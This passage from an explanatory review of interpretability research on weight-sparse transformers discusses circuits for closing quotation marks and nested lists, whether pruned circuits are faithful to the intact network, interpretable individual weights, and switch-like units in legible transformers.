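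Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. The mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94%, of the attention. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark.

Every node in this circuit has a short name that fits the algorithm. One output channel of the head kept its meaning across all the training text: it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team picked this channel as a good example, and not all nodes were as clean. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels had 41 connections in total, 32 of which played no part in closing strings.

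A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages the output of an open-bracket detector over the preceding tokens and writes the result to a channel that Gao and colleagues call "list depth". A later head checks whether the value is high enough for a nested list. "List depth" is another name that is nearly right but does not fit the algorithm, because the channel measures the share of tokens that open a bracket. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give the same value, 0.05, as one in 20, so a long nested list can look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the full network. Dense models of similar ability made it too.

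Making a network sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers found it hard to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Harder tasks still involved polysemantic nodes, and the researchers suggest that a little superposition may be worth having even when connections are scarce.

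### Circuits that appear during pruning

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead of connections, which avoids the problem with the 16-fold figure. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

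Pruning did not always find the circuit that the intact network used. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names after pruning, but in the intact network it was positive for male names. Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit for this task that was right more than 95% of the time and had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she". Removing thousands of nodes changes a network substantially, so searching for which ones to remove can create new behavior as well as isolate existing behavior.

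Another task had two people in each sentence, and the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by detecting the second person's gender and producing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the intact model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

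Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. These circuits also came from setting removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits, but those circuits may have been less faithful. The quotation-mark circuit has better support than most because the team also tested its nodes by changing their activations. But a small circuit whose nodes have plausible names is weak evidence if researchers checked the names only after pruning.

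Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For example, if removing a weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010, but keeping it where the rule applies limits the rise to 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, cover no more than half of the text, and leave little effect elsewhere.

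Two sparse models had reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of their nonzero weights, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. The fairest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%, because those two models share the same architecture and training data. A single weight in a dense network rarely has much effect, so any rule for it is hard to confirm. The low percentages therefore do not show that the dense networks' neurons cannot be named.

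### Clean detectors without names

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tried to make each unit work like a switch. In the MLP layers of this 125-million-parameter model, units compute pairs of values A and B between 0 and 1, and combine them as AB ("A and B") or A(1 − B) ("A and not B"). A penalty on v(1 − v) pushes each value v towards 0 or 1. Used alone, it left many values stuck, because

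average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v,

where μ is the average of v. A value that is always 0 has no penalty, and neither does one that switches between 0 and 1. Oskin therefore added a penalty for values that hardly vary.

In the most legible version, 78% of the MLP values were clean detectors, meaning they varied with the input and were close to 0 or 1 more than half the time. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one. But only 38.7% of the values had an effect on the output that matched a nameable category of words. These results come from a single training run.

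The gap matters because a clean switch need not correspond to a concept. A value that was 1 for "Tuesday", "copper" and "although" and 0 for everything else would count as a clean switch. Some of the gap may come from the naming method, which read each unit's effect directly as output words. This works badly in the middle layers, where a readout trained for each layer was four to seven times as accurate. With that readout, Oskin found a unit that contributed "opposite" when the model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". But abstract concepts were also spread over many units, so making the units decisive did not give each concept its own unit.

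Adding a further penalty on units that fire together moved one concept that had been spread across 562 units into a single unit, with no loss of quality on the measures used. If that result holds more widely, at least some of the spreading of concepts across units is redundant, and a network can remove it without running out of capacity.

### Other reasons a sparse network is easier to read

Superposition predicts that neurons will be easier to name when training discourages sharing, but so do other explanations. If a layer has enough neurons for its features but the features don't line up with individual neurons, limiting the number of weights will favour aligning them, because each feature then needs fewer connections. It will also discourage sharing that arose by chance. Sparse training might also change the algorithm by favouring variables that the network can compute from a few inputs,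 which are often variables that people have words for. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 also became much more readable without any penalty on sharing.

The drop in performance is better evidence for superposition, since giving each feature its own neuron should barely reduce performance if there are enough neurons for all of them. But removing 999 of every 1,000 weights also limits what a network can compute, even if no features share a neuron. A more specific test would vary how rare the features are. If superposition explains the drop, it should mainly affect rare features, which in theory are more likely to share neurons. There is no obvious reason for a general loss of computing power to affect rare features most.

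### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Even a completely readable sparse network may work differently from a dense one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2's attention before and after training that made it sparse. The important connections overlapped only partly, though more than chance would predict, and some of the computation had moved to new routes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

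Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they switched the channel that classifies quotation marks from its value for double quotes to its value for single quotes, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

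This shows that the dense model has a direction that controls the choice of quotation mark, but not that it computes that choice through the same connections as the sparse model, especially since the team had trained the sparse model to match it. The mistake on long lists is more independent evidence, because the dense models that made it had no bridges to the sparse one. But averaging over earlier tokens is easy for any attention head, so the dense models could make the same mistake with parts that are much harder to name.
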